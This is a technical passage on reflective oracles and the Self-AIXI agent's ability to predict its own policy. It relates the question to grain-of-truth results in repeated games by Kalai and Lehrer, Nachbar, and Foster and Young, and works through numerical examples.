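The rules do not restrict the completion of a program that runs forever after every history, so one can set its crossover values to match any policy. Wyeth and colleagues show that a reflective oracle with these values exists, by fixing the answers about this program and applying the fixed-point theorem to the answers about all the others. Every policy is therefore computable relative to some reflective oracle. One such policy plays left at step n exactly when the nth ordinary program halts. An oracle that encodes this policy solves the halting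 problem, and by the argument of Leike and colleagues it cannot be limit-computable.

No single oracle makes every policy computable, because there are only countably many programs. The reflective policy class therefore depends on the oracle, although it always includes every ordinary computable policy, whose program never needs the oracle.

Showing that a policy is computable with some reflective oracle therefore does very little to show that an agent can predict itself. The unrewarded Self-AIXI agent of the previous section makes incomputable moves, and a program with access to some reflective oracle can compute them. But that agent's self-model still covers only the old class, as it would with a stronger halting oracle. An agent's policy belongs to its own class only if the same oracle that defines the class is also enough to compute the mixture over that class and the choice of action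 based on it.

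## Is the self-predictive agent inside the reflective class?

The self-predictive agent is inside the reflective class, provided that it may randomize between equally good actions. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class contains a self-model that dominates the whole class, and a Self-AIXI policy based on that self-model. Meulemans and colleagues also solve the problem with reflective oracles, and with their own variant of them. But an agent whose policy is in the class can still act badly forever, and random exploration again rules this out.

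### A self-model that belongs to its own class

Suppose the prior weights of the policies add up to 1 and a program can compute them to any precision. A program with the oracle can then draw the mixture's next action by rejection sampling, a method that Wyeth and colleagues credit to an earlier paper by Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor:

1. Pick a policy from the class at random, according to the prior weights.
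2. Let it choose an action at each step of the history so far, given the percepts in that history.
3. If all its actions match the history, output its next action. Otherwise, start again.

With the two candidates "mostly left" and "coin" and the history left, left, right, an attempt matches the history with probability 0.103, so the program needs about ten attempts on average. "Mostly left" accounts for 39 per cent of the matches, which is its weight under Bayes' rule, and the program outputs left with probability 0.657, as before. The method works only if the policies run in step 2 finish, because one that ran forever would block it.

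Priors based on program length are harder to handle. Their weights usually add up to less than 1, and programs can only approximate them from below. Let S(a₁…a_t) be the weighted sum of the probabilities that the policies give to the actions a₁…a_t. A program with the oracle can approximate S from below. But a forecast is a ratio of two such sums, and raising the lower bound on the denominator lowers the estimate of the ratio. So there may be no way to approximate the forecast from below, even with the oracle.

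For their Theorem 20, Wyeth and colleagues construct a program Q that uses a different denominator. Q has access to its own source code, and ζ is its completion. After a history h with actions a₁…a_t, Q outputs action a with probability

S(a₁…a_t a) / ζ(a₁…a_t).

Q finds the denominator by binary search, querying the oracle about itself rather than running itself. Since it can compute the denominator to any precision, it can approximate the ratio from below.

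Q turns rising lower bounds into a random choice by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, one digit at a time, while laying labelled segments end to end from 0. Whenever the lower bound for left rises, Q adds a segment labelled "left" that is as long as the increase, and it does the same for right. Once the digits place the number inside a segment, Q outputs that segment's label. If the number lies beyond all the segments, Q runs forever, and completion assigns the missing probability to the actions.

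For example, suppose "mostly left" and "coin" have weights of only 0.4 each:

| Move | Q outputs left | Q outputs right | Q runs forever | A possible completed probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2, after left | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The completed policy plays left twice with probability 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, which is more than the weighted sum S = 0.424. This holds in general because completion never lowers the probability of an action:

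ζ(a₁…a_t a) ≥ ζ(a₁…a_t) · S(a₁…a_t a) / ζ(a₁…a_t) = S(a₁…a_t a).

S is at least each policy's weight times that policy's probability, so ζ dominates every policy in the class. ζ is also in the class, because it is the completion of a program. If the weights sum to less than 1, ζ may not be exactly a Bayesian mixture, but merging requires only dominance.

### From forecasts to a choice of action

Self-AIXI next needs the values of its actions. Because of discounting, a program can ignore sufficiently distant rewards and keep the error as small as desired. The remaining rewards form a finite sum, each multiplied by forecasts from ζ and ξ. If a program with the oracle can compute both models' forecasts to any precision, it can also compute the values to any precision.

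Good estimates are not enough to choose an action, because no estimate can reveal that two values are exactly equal. In Theorem 18, Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a comparison program that outputs left with probability

½ · [ 1 + Q(h, left) − Q(h, right) ],

where Q(h, a) is the value of action a. The agent queries the oracle on whether this probability is above ½, and plays left if the answer is 1 and right if it is 0. In the two-step example at the start, Self-AIXI valued left at 0.6 and right at 0.546. The comparison program then outputs left with probability 0.527, so the oracle has to answer 1 and the agent plays left. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good. With more than two actions, the agent compares each one in turn with the best so far.

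Theorem 18 shows that the class contains an optimal policy for every environment whose forecasts are estimable with the oracle, so it contains AIXI's policy for any such ξ. Theorems 30 and 31 use the same comparison on the values Q^ζ_ξ to obtain a Self-AIXI policy in the class.

The agent's policy is in the class from the start. The program that estimates ζ and ξ and compares the values is on the list of all programs, so ζ gives it some weight before the agent computes its policy. ζ's forecasts depend on what this program does, and what the program does depends on ζ's forecasts, but a reflective oracle's answers are consistent with both. If the program is 10,000 bits long and has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the total expected error of the agent's self-predictions is at most 10,000 × ln 2, or about 6,900 nats.

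The repeated choice between L and R shows that the policy has to be stochastic. R gives a reward of 0.45, and L gives a reward of 1 one step later if g follows, so with γ = 0.9 the two actions are equally good when the forecast of g is about ½. With the ordinary universal class, this example led to a contradiction when we considered a contrarian policy that always plays L, then plays b if π_S would have chosen L and g if π_S would have chosen R. The reflective class contains this contrarian, so the self-model learns to predict it. If π_S kept choosing L with certainty, the forecast of g would fall towards 0 and R would become the better choice. If π_S kept choosing R with certainty, the forecast would rise towards 1 and L would become the better choice. So on the contrarian's histories, π_S must eventually face an exact tie in every round. A tie requires a forecast of g of about ½, and the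 contrarian plays g as often as π_S would choose R, so π_S must choose each action with probability close to ½.

### The environments that the two theorems allow

Theorem 30 uses an oracle only for actions. The world-model ξ must dominate its environment class, and a program without the oracle must be able to compute ξ's forecasts to any precision. A single known computable environment qualifies, and so does the context tree mixture that Catt and colleagues used in their experiments. The class of all environments with estimable forecasts does not qualify, because no program can list all its members and nothing else.

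Theorem 31 removes this limit by giving environments the same oracle as policies. Its environment class contains the completion of every program that outputs percepts and may query the oracle. This includes every ordinary computable environment, as well as worlds in which other agents use the same oracle.

Separate oracles for policies and environments would have to be chosen together. The agent has to estimate ξ, so its program needs the environments' oracle, and an environment that contains a similar agent needs the policies' oracle. Each oracle would therefore have to answer queries about programs that call the other. The single typed oracle described in the previous section makes all these answers consistent at once. Letting environments query an oracle for actions would not be enough, because that oracle cannot complete programs that output percepts, and without completion no program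 could list the environment class.

The shared oracle also changes the outcome for the agent that never receives a reward. With the ordinary universal classes, its moves were incomputable, so its policy was outside the class. Suppose this agent stopped randomizing at some point in the reflective setting. A program with the oracle could then reproduce all its moves, and the environment class would contain a world that gives a reward of 1 forever once the agent makes any other move. As before, the agent would eventually deviate to collect that reward, which is a contradiction. So the unrewarded agent never stops randomizing, and no environment in the class can reliably predict its moves.

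### A dominant self-model can still mislead

Wyeth and colleagues say that they do not address Catt and colleagues' off-policy condition. Their theorems therefore prove that the agent learns to predict itself, but not that it comes to act as well as AIXI. A counterexample shows that the latter cannot be proved for every dominant self-model in the reflective class. This counterexample is derived from the definitions and is not a published result.

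Let the agent face the L/R choice repeatedly, with pauses so long that only the current round matters. R gives 0.6, and L gives 1 if the agent then plays g and 0 if it plays b. Start with any dominant self-model ζ₀ in the class. Let D be the policy that copies ζ₀'s probabilities at every step, except that it always plays b after L. The agent's self-model is

ζ = 0.1 ζ₀ + 0.9 D,

where the weights apply to the probabilities of whole runs of actions. A program with the oracle can compute ζ, so ζ is in the class. It also gives every run at least a tenth of the probability that ζ₀ does, so it dominates the class.

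ζ₀ and D give the same probability to any run up to and including the first L. Playing L for the first time therefore does not shift any weight from D to ζ₀, and the forecast of g after it is at most 0.1. The agent values L at no more than 0.1 and plays R in every round. If it did play L, it would certainly take g and receive 1. By Theorem 30 its policy is in the class, and it comes to predict its own moves almost perfectly, but it gives up 0.4 in every round, whichever reflective oracle it uses.

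This self-model is contrived, like the prior in Meulemans and colleagues' counterexample. A more natural self-model might lead to better behaviour, but membership in the class does not guarantee it.

### The exploring agent is in the class too

Kim and Lee need no off-policy condition for their exploring version of Self-AIXI, but they assume without proof that its policy is in the class. This follows from Wyeth and colleagues' construction. With probability τ, the agent picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it uses the oracle to compare values as above. If τ is computable, a program with the oracle can do all of this and halts with probability 1, so the policy is in the reflective class. Kim and Lee allow random tie-breaking, so their proof covers this agent.

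Together, the two results give a guarantee with no unproved condition on the agent. If the prior weights over the reflective policies and environments can be computed to any precision and add up to 1, then with probability 1 the exploring agent's value eventually comes within about 2τ/(1 − γ) of the best possible value. This holds in any environment in the reflective class, which includes every ordinary computable environment.

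In the example with D, exploration lets the agent rule D out. With τ = 0.01, the agent plays L in about one round in 200, and then almost always takes g. D never plays g after L, so one round of L followed by g reduces D's weight to zero. From then on the forecasts come from ζ₀, which learns that the agent takes g.

### Forecasting rewards in place of actions

Kim and Lee's other agent, AIQI, forecasts the return of each available action instead of modeling its policy and its environment separately. The return is the agent's discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. For example, if rewards are 0 or 1, γ = ½, H = 2 and M = 4, the possible returns are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the agent forecasts a probability for each. It takes the action with the highest expected return, except when it explores. Because the agent learns the return for a step only after H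 steps, it uses several predictors in rotation, each of which handles only every Nth step, with N at least H.

The same circularity arises here because the reward on the second step depends on the agent's next action, which depends on its predictors. Kim and Lee therefore require each predictor to be a mixture over a class that contains the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy in the true environment, so a single condition covers both the agent and its environment.

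Kim and Lee satisfy this condition by including in the class every return predictor whose forecasts a program with a fixed reflective oracle can compute to any precision. They assume that such a program can also compute the true environment's forecasts to any precision. A program can then use the oracle to compute AIQI's action probabilities and combine them with the environment's forecasts to get the distribution of returns over H steps, so the class contains that distribution. As with Self-AIXI, this works only if the agent may break ties at random.

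### What the self-model's forecasts can compute

The counterexample with D relied on a closure property. Any policy that a program can compute from the forecasts of a member of the reflective class is also in the class. Kusum proves the corresponding result for predictors of binary sequences. Solomonoff's prior lacks this property, since rescaling its forecasts to sum to 1 gives a predictor outside its class.

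Kusum also considers whether, conversely, a program can compute every predictor in the class from a dominant one's forecasts. Dominance alone does not ensure this. For any predictor that gives every finite string a positive probability, Kusum constructs another whose probabilities are always within a factor of 2 of the original's, but which no program can compute from the original. The construction encodes an incomputable sequence of bits by changing the forecasts after the strings 0, 10, 110 and so on. No sequence of observations can begin with more than one of these strings, so the changes never accumulate.

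The same strings can also store useful information. Kusum numbers every pair of a program e and a history σ. If the pair has number n, the modified predictor's forecast of a 1 after n − 1 ones and a zero is

1/3 + p/3,

where p is the completed probability that program e outputs 1 after σ. Everywhere else, the forecasts stay the same. For instance, if pair 250 has p = 0.6, the predictor forecasts a 1 with probability 0.533 after 249 ones and a zero. Multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6 again.

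The modified predictor is in the reflective class and gives every string at least a third of the probability the original predictor gave it, so it still dominates the class. The change adds at most ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, to the bound on its total prediction error. Programs with access to the modified predictor's forecasts can compute every predictor in the class and, by the closure result, no others. Kusum leaves open whether the original predictor already had this property, and whether any dominant predictor in the class lacks it.

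However, closure alone does not put Self-AIXI's policy in the class. Self-AIXI's probability of playing left jumps from 0 to 1 as the value of left minus the value of right passes zero. A program could use the forecasts to compute a policy whose probability of left rises smoothly with this difference, but estimates of the values do not determine what Self-AIXI does at the jump, so Theorem 18 needs the oracle query.

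### Is a shared oracle artificial?

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players in a game use the same reflective oracle. They think the assumption is more sensible for self-prediction, where a single agent uses one oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment. The true environment does not have to use the oracle, as long as it is in the reflective environment class. They also speculate that members of a common culture, or subagents within one mind, might share an oracle.

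This reply is convincing for a single agent in an ordinary computable world, because the agent does not have to coordinate with anyone. It is weaker if the world contains agents that use a different oracle. Since every policy is computable with some reflective oracle, the behaviour of these other agents may lie outside the first agent's environment class. The first agent's world-model might then lack a grain of truth, even though its self-model would still have one.

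The reply also leaves open which oracle the agent should use, and this can matter even when there is only one agent. In the single L/R choice, with a self-model that gives equal weight to the agent's own program and a random policy, three policies were self-consistent: playing L always, never, or with probability 1/8. Wyeth and colleagues' method for extending a partial set of consistent answers to a full reflective oracle yields an oracle for each of the three. The same program therefore earns 1 with one oracle, 0.6 with another and 0.65 on average with a third, and the agent's preferences do not determine which oracle it uses.

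Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any policy besides the ordinary computable ones belongs to the reflective class whichever oracle defines it.

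## Do impossibility results about players who predict each other apply?

Game theorists first encountered the problem of a policy class that must contain policies computed from the class itself when they studied players who learn to predict each other. Two theorems show that in many games, players cannot all predict each other and respond optimally to their predictions. Neither theorem applies to the reflective class, but only because the class violates one assumption of each. Both proofs use a game in which a player can gain by being unpredictable, so neither applies directly to an agent that predicts only itself.

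### Where the grain of truth comes from

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees everyone's past actions, and starts with beliefs about the other players' strategies (game theorists' word for policies). Each player follows a strategy that maximizes their expected discounted payoff under those beliefs. The beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give positive weight, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

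With a grain of truth, merging makes each player's forecasts of future play accurate. Each player also responds optimally to those forecasts, so play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. More exactly, for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a time after which the probabilities of future play are within ε of those in some approximate equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy. Absolute continuity is enough for this result, as it was for merging.

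The players may still hold false beliefs about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. According to *Belief Learning*, an encyclopedia article on these models, Kalai and Lehrer deal with this by altering the strategies at histories that play never reaches, so that the altered strategies form an equilibrium and produce the same play.

The theorem assumes the grain of truth. Writing down a class of strategies and a prior over it is easy, but it is hard to find a rich class that also contains the best responses to beliefs over that class.

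### A class that works until tit-for-tat joins it

The small class described earlier for the repeated prisoner's dilemma has this property. It has one strategy for each round in which a player could first defect, and one that never defects first. All of them punish any defection by defecting forever. Suppose that in each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

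Let γ be 0.9, so that mutual cooperation forever is worth 30 discounted points and mutual defection forever is worth 10. The table gives the total value of four plans against three opponents. Tit-for-tat, which is not yet in the class, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action.

| Player's plan | Opponent never defects first | Opponent defects from round 2 | Opponent plays tit-for-tat |
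|---|---|---|---|
| Defect forever | 14.00 | 14.00 | 14.00 |
| Cooperate once, then defect forever | 15.60 | 12.00 | 15.60 |
| Cooperate until the opponent defects, then defect forever | 30.00 | 11.10 | 30.00 |
| Defect once, cooperate twice, and continue only if the opponent cooperates in round 3 | 12.29 | 12.29 | 29.30 |

Suppose the player assigns probability 0.3 to the opponent never defecting first and 0.7 to the opponent defecting from round 2. Cooperating until the opponent defects is then the best plan, worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 11.1 = 16.77. If the first probability were below about 0.15, defecting forever would be better. Both plans belong to the class. The last plan in the table does not, and it is worth only 12.29, because every opponent in the class answers the first defection by defecting forever. So the only choice that matters is when to defect first, and best responses stay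 in the class.

If tit-for-tat is added to the class and the player gives it the probability of 0.3 instead, cooperating until the opponent defects is still worth 16.77, but the last plan is now worth 0.3 × 29.3 + 0.7 × 12.29 = 17.39. That plan earns 5 points against the opponent in round 1, before a possible defection in round 2, and then restores cooperation if the opponent is tit-for-tat. No strategy in the enlarged class does this, and none is worth more than 16.77. Even if the player spread 1 per cent of the weight over the remaining members, so that each had a positive probability, the last plan would still beat all of them.

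So after a single natural addition, the class no longer contains a best response to some beliefs over it. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

### Why rich classes lack their own best responses

John Nachbar showed that the difficulty is general. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996) starts with an example in matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Each player believes the other is using one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin toss in every round.

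Suppose each strategy has weight 1/3. If the matcher sees heads in the first round, the weight on "always heads" rises to 2/3 and the forecast probability of heads rises to 5/6. A best response therefore has to depend on the opponent's earlier play, which none of the three strategies does.

The players' forecasts can then stay wrong forever. Suppose both players show heads in round 1 and then respond to what they saw. The matcher stays with heads, the mismatcher switches to tails, and the mismatcher wins every round from then on. The matcher has seen heads once and then only tails. Of the three candidates, only the coin could have produced that sequence, so the matcher keeps forecasting heads with probability 1/2 and sees no gain in switching.

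Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves that larger classes have the same problem. Wyeth and colleagues state the result as a conflict between four conditions:

- *Learnability*: if the players use strategies from the class, each learns to forecast the other's next action.
- *Caution and symmetry*: the class contains simple variants of its members, such as one that swaps heads and tails, and the same strategies are available to both players.
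- *Purity*: for every randomizing strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- *Consistency*: each player has a best response, or nearly a best response, in the class.

The conflict arises in matching pennies for any deterministic strategy s in the matcher's class. The mismatcher's class contains, by caution and symmetry, the strategy that always shows the opposite of what s shows, which Nachbar calls an "evil twin" of s. s loses every round against this twin. By learnability, a matcher who follows s against the twin will come to forecast these losses and see that tossing a coin would win half the time. So no deterministic strategy in the matcher's class is a best response to the matcher's beliefs.

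Consistency fails even if players randomize, because a player who responds optimally randomizes only between equally good actions. If a randomizing strategy were a best response, the deterministic strategy that the purity condition provides would be one too, but no deterministic strategy in the class is a best response. The argument also covers nearly best responses, because the fixed probability in the purity condition limits how much worse the deterministic strategy can be.

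The theorem holds for any level of patience in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games. It covers classes defined by any standard limit on complexity, such as strategies that remember only the last k rounds or that a computer program can carry out. It does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is better in any single round whatever the opponent does.

### How the reflective class avoids the conflict

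The reflective class violates purity but meets the other three conditions. It meets them because it has a dominating member that can serve as each player's belief, a program can rename actions, and the oracle's tie-breaking puts best responses in the class.

Wyeth and colleagues show the violation with a diagonal policy much like the one described earlier. At its nth move, it queries the oracle about whether the nth program on the list plays left with probability above 1/2, then plays right if the answer is 1 and left if it is 0. Any deterministic policy in the class appears somewhere on the list, say at number 70. Because the oracle's answer about a deterministic policy is never random, the diagonal policy always takes the other action at move 70. So no deterministic policy in the class always takes actions that the diagonal policy might take.

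With ordinary programs, purity is easy to satisfy. A program can estimate a policy's probability of left to within 0.1, then play left if the estimate is at least 0.5 and right otherwise. The action it picks always has a probability of at least 0.4 under the policy, and the program picks the same action every time it runs. With a reflective oracle, the estimate can vary from run to run because the oracle may answer borderline queries at random, so the program's action may vary too.

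Nachbar argues for purity on the grounds that a randomizing strategy is more complicated than some of the deterministic strategies it mixes, so a cautious player who considers the randomizing strategy should also consider those simpler ones. In the reflective class, however, the deterministic version can be harder to compute than the randomizing one.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem therefore applies to Bayesian players who use the dominating member of the reflective class as their belief about each opponent. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that in any computable repeated game, such players eventually play nearly as they would in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies with very impatient players, both end up showing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response. In matching pennies, however, those responses need not belong to the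 class.

This reply answers the theorem, but much of Nachbar's point remains correct. *Belief Learning* concludes from the theorem that if learnability and consistency both hold, the players' beliefs must already be partly in equilibrium, since they exclude strategies that a cautious player would include. In the reflective class, the shared oracle creates this partial equilibrium before play begins. It determines how often each player breaks a tie in favour of heads, and both players' beliefs are consistent with its answers.

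Norman (2022) weakens learnability instead. He proves that play converges to equilibrium if players can learn to predict optimal play, even if they could not learn to predict every strategy in the class. This weaker condition is compatible with consistency in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

### Payoffs that rule out exact ties

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about the players' priors, or even that the players are Bayesian. In their example, two people play matching pennies for prizes such as ice cream cones and bags of chips, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. The formal model adds a small random number, drawn from a continuous density, to every payoff before the first round. Each player learns only their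 own payoffs, which then stay fixed.

Suppose first that the players care only about the current round. Let the matcher get x for matching on heads, y for matching on tails, and 0 otherwise. If the matcher forecasts heads with probability p, then showing heads is worth px and showing tails is worth (1 − p)y. The two are equal only if

p = y / (x + y).

With x = 1 and y = 1.02, p would have to be exactly 51/101, or about 0.505. But the matcher's forecast depends only on past actions and initial beliefs. It can't depend on x and y, because the mismatcher doesn't know them and so can't act on them. Each history therefore gives a single value of p, and a random draw of x and y has probability zero of satisfying the equation for that value. There are only countably many finite histories, so with probability 1 the matcher is not indifferent after any of them. The same holds for the mismatcher.

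Each player therefore chooses one side with certainty in every round. If both also had accurate forecasts, the player who was about to lose would switch sides. So in every round at least one of them has an inaccurate forecast.

The proof is harder for patient players, because a later benefit could make up for a loss now. Foster and Young show that if both players learned to predict each other, neither could expect to do much better than break even, and both would have to randomize for many rounds in a row. Each would then be indifferent between showing heads throughout those rounds and showing tails throughout. If the run of rounds is long enough, the value of showing heads throughout minus the value of showing tails throughout strictly increases with the player's payoffs for heads. Since the payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, this difference has probability zero of being exactly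 zero, as indifference requires. So with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not approach an equilibrium.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that the reflective class is countable and gives each policy positive weight, so it cannot handle payoffs perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. When programs with the oracle can compute the payoffs, two actions can tie exactly in value. This is because the oracle determines how to complete programs that may never halt, and these completions affect the mixture's forecasts enough to produce a tie.

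The reply does not refute Foster and Young's theorem. Only countably many payoffs are computable with a given oracle, so a payoff drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one of them. Every real number is computable with some reflective oracle, so one could avoid this problem by choosing the oracle after the draw, but the players' forecasts could then depend on each other's private payoffs through the oracle, which Foster and Young rule out.

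Whether the impossibility results apply depends on where the payoffs come from. If they come from a finite grid, however fine, every combination has positive probability and the players' beliefs can contain a grain of truth. *Belief Learning* explains that a player who learns to predict play in this case eventually forecasts as well as if they knew the opponent's payoffs. If the payoffs come from a continuous density, a player can learn how opponents with random payoffs behave on average, but never enough to predict the choice of the particular opponent they face, which looks random even though it is not.

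The theorem also requires exact optimization. A player who accepts a small loss can randomize whenever two actions are nearly equally good, so the argument about exact ties no longer applies. Nachbar's theorem covers players who accept small losses, which makes it a more serious obstacle for any realistic learner.

### What carries over to an agent that predicts itself

A self-predictive agent faces the same circularity, because it computes its policy from a class that has to contain that policy. The class may well also contain an evil twin, a policy that always does the opposite of π_S, but this is harmless because the twin never acts and the agent only needs to predict the policy that does.

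Suppose an agent's class consists of the three strategies that failed in matching pennies, "always left", "always right" and a fair coin, but the agent knows that left always gives reward 1 and right always gives reward 0. The class is closed under swapping the actions, it contains deterministic counterparts of the coin, and the mixture learns to predict each member. Self-AIXI plays left after every history, so its policy is also in the class, and all four conditions hold together. Nachbar's theorem does not apply because it assumes that no action is best against everything the opponent might do, and here left is always best.

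Exact ties also matter less. An agent alone in a known world does not need to hide its next move, so it does not have to randomize. If random perturbations remove all ties, Self-AIXI's policy is deterministic. Then, under the mild conditions given earlier, adding that policy to the class does not change the agent's choices.

A counting problem remains if the designer fixes the class before nature draws the rewards. Suppose an agent faces the L/R choice repeatedly and cares only about the current round. R gives a reward of x, and L gives 1 if the agent then plays g. The agent chooses L whenever it forecasts g with probability above x. If its forecasts after different histories come arbitrarily close to every number in some interval, then any two values of x in that interval lead to different choices after some history, and so to different policies. A countable class contains the right policy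 for only countably many values of x, so if x is drawn from a continuous distribution on that interval, π_S is almost surely outside the class. This argument covers the whole policy, including choices after histories that never occur, so the agent may still learn to predict its actual moves.

An environment can also act as the opponent. In the earlier example of a world that runs the agent's self-model and rewards the less likely action, the agent is in effect playing matching pennies against its own forecaster, so its policy is outside the class. The proof that the unrewarded agent lies outside the ordinary universal classes also requires no opponent, only a world that might reward a deviation. Nachbar's and Foster and Young's theorems therefore do not apply directly when there is no opponent, but the policy can still be outside the class.

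Wyeth and colleagues leave the general connection between the grain of truth problem and self-prediction to future work. One way to connect them is to treat an agent's successive choices as players who share the same rewards. Consider the agent in the single L/R choice that always plays R for 0.6 because it expects to play g only half the time after L. The first player makes its first choice, and the second player makes its second. As in Kalai and Lehrer's construction, one can change the second player's strategy at the history that play never reaches, so that it plays g half the time. R is then the first player's best response, and the second player can't gain by changing its strategy because it never moves. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, although both players would earn 1 if the first played L and the second played g. Players who predict each other accurately can stay in an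 equilibrium that is bad for all of them, and a single agent that predicts itself accurately can keep a bad policy in the same way.

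## What still holds when the policy lies outside the class?

An agent whose policy lies outside its class keeps two guarantees. Its self-model still forecasts its actions almost as well, in total, as the best policy in the class does, and its world-model still learns to predict what follows the actions the agent takes. But its forecasts of its own actions are no longer guaranteed to become accurate. They may still become accurate if policies in the class come close enough to its own. Otherwise, the weights may settle on a poor approximation or never settle.

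### A limit on losses relative to the class

When the agent takes action a after history h, the self-model's log loss for that step is −ln ζ(a | h). The loss is 0 if the self-model assigned the action probability 1, 0.69 nats if it assigned 1/2, and 4.6 nats if it assigned 1/100. The self-model's probability for a run of actions is the product of its probabilities for each step, so the losses add up to −ln ζ(a₁…a_t).

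For every policy π in the class, ζ(a₁…a_t) is at least ω(π) · π(a₁…a_t). Taking negative logarithms gives

−ln ζ(a₁…a_t) ≤ −ln π(a₁…a_t) + ln (1/ω(π)).

The self-model's total loss exceeds that of any policy π in the class by at most ln(1/ω(π)), where ω(π) is the policy's weight. For a policy with weight 2⁻²⁰, the excess is at most 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9 nats, over the agent's life. The inequality holds for every sequence of actions because its derivation doesn't use the agent's real policy.

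The bound also holds for every policy in the class at once. Suppose one policy has weight 2⁻⁵ and loses 0.3 nats per step, while another has weight 2⁻²⁰ and loses 0.2. The first policy gives the better bound for about 100 steps, and the second does after that. Leike assumes that the true process is in the class, but mentions prediction with expert advice as a well-known approach to the unrealizable case, where it is not. The guarantees of that approach also compare a forecaster with the best of a set of experts, and here the policies are the experts.

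But the best policy in the class may be useless. Suppose a known environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action matches the next entry in a repeating pattern: left, left, left, right, left, right, right, right. With γ = 0.4, the immediate reward outweighs everything later, so Self-AIXI follows the pattern. Let its class contain the policies whose probability of left depends only on the last two actions and is a multiple of 0.1 between 0.1 and 0.9. There are 9⁴ = 6,561 such policies, and each has the same weight. (On the first move, they act as if two rights had come before.)

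In each cycle of eight steps, every pair of actions occurs twice, followed once by left and once by right. A policy that plays left with probability p after a given pair loses a total of −ln p − ln (1 − p) over the pair's two occurrences. This is smallest at p = 1/2, where it is about 0.69 nats per step. So no policy in the class predicts the agent better than a fair coin. After 1,000 cycles the coin has lost 5,545 nats, and the self-model has lost at most 8.8 more. The guarantee holds, but the self-model still loses about 0.69 nats per step, while a policy that remembered three actions could predict every move.

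This agent acts perfectly even though it cannot predict itself, but it underestimates how well it will do. It is sure of the next reward but expects to get only half of the later ones, so it values its position at about 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, when the true value is 1.

A richer class would let the self-model predict this pattern, but no class would let it predict most patterns much better than a fair coin does. For fixed percepts, the self-model's probabilities for the 2ᵗ possible runs of t actions add up to 1, so at most one run in a thousand can have a probability above 1,000 × 2⁻ᵗ. On every other run, the self-model's total loss is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, lower than a fair coin's.

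### What the world-model still learns

Catt and colleagues prove in their Lemma 13 that the world-model merges with the true environment μ under any policy, provided that μ is in M. Write ξ^π and μ^π for the distributions over histories when π acts in ξ and in μ. Both contain the same factors for π's actions, so

ξ^π(h) ≥ w(μ) · μ^π(h)

for every history h, whether or not π is in the policy class. The merging theorem then applies. Lemma 14, the counterpart for the self-model, holds only for policies in P.

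Lemma 13 compares two futures in which the agent follows the same policy. Self-AIXI, however, forecasts its future by combining ξ with ζ. If D is the total variation distance between two forecasts of the future after h, then

D(ξ^ζ, μ^{π_S}) ≤ D(ξ^ζ, ξ^{π_S}) + D(ξ^{π_S}, μ^{π_S}).

The last term goes to zero by Lemma 13. The term before it measures the self-model's error, and it may stay large unless the policy class contains the agent's policy in some sense.

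The lemma also does not cover actions that the agent never takes. Both distributions give probability zero to every history that contains such an action, so they can agree perfectly while ξ is wrong about what the action would lead to. Leike similarly notes that an agent learns the value of its own policy but not the values of the alternatives.

The two kinds of error can combine. Suppose that left always pays 0.6, while right always pays 1 in one environment and 0 in another, and the agent gives each environment a weight of 1/2. Let the policy class contain only the fair coin, and let γ = 0.9. AIXI would try right, which it values at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.77, because it would go back to left if right paid nothing. Self-AIXI expects to toss a coin at every later step whatever it learns, so it sees no benefit in finding out what right pays. It expects 0.55 per later step, and so values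 left at 0.555 and right at 0.545.

The agent therefore plays left forever. Both environments predict its percepts perfectly, so their weights never change. The agent also keeps forecasting 0.55 for later rewards, although it receives 0.6 each time, because the self-model gives half the probability to an action whose payoff the agent never tests.

Adding the agent's policy to the class would bring the agent's estimate of its own value close to 0.6 but, as shown earlier, would not change Self-AIXI's choices. If right in fact gives a reward of 1, the agent would still get 0.4 less reward than it could at every step.

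### Learning a policy that is not in the class

Merging requires only absolute continuity, so the self-model can learn to predict some policies outside the class. Whether it can learn to predict a policy that departs from a member only finitely often depends on the rest of the class.

An agent plays right at steps 3 and 7 and left at every other step, and its policy class contains only "always left" and the fair coin. The first right, at step 3, rules out "always left". From then on its self-model is the fair coin, even though it plays only left after step 7.

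Now let the class contain the policies "toss a fair coin for n steps, then always play left" for n = 1, 2, 3, ..., with weights 2⁻ⁿ. The agent's policy is still not in the class. But the member with n = 7 has weight 2⁻⁷ and gives the agent's moves a probability of 2⁻⁷. The self-model's total loss is therefore at most 14 × ln 2, or 9.7 nats, so it learns to predict the agent.

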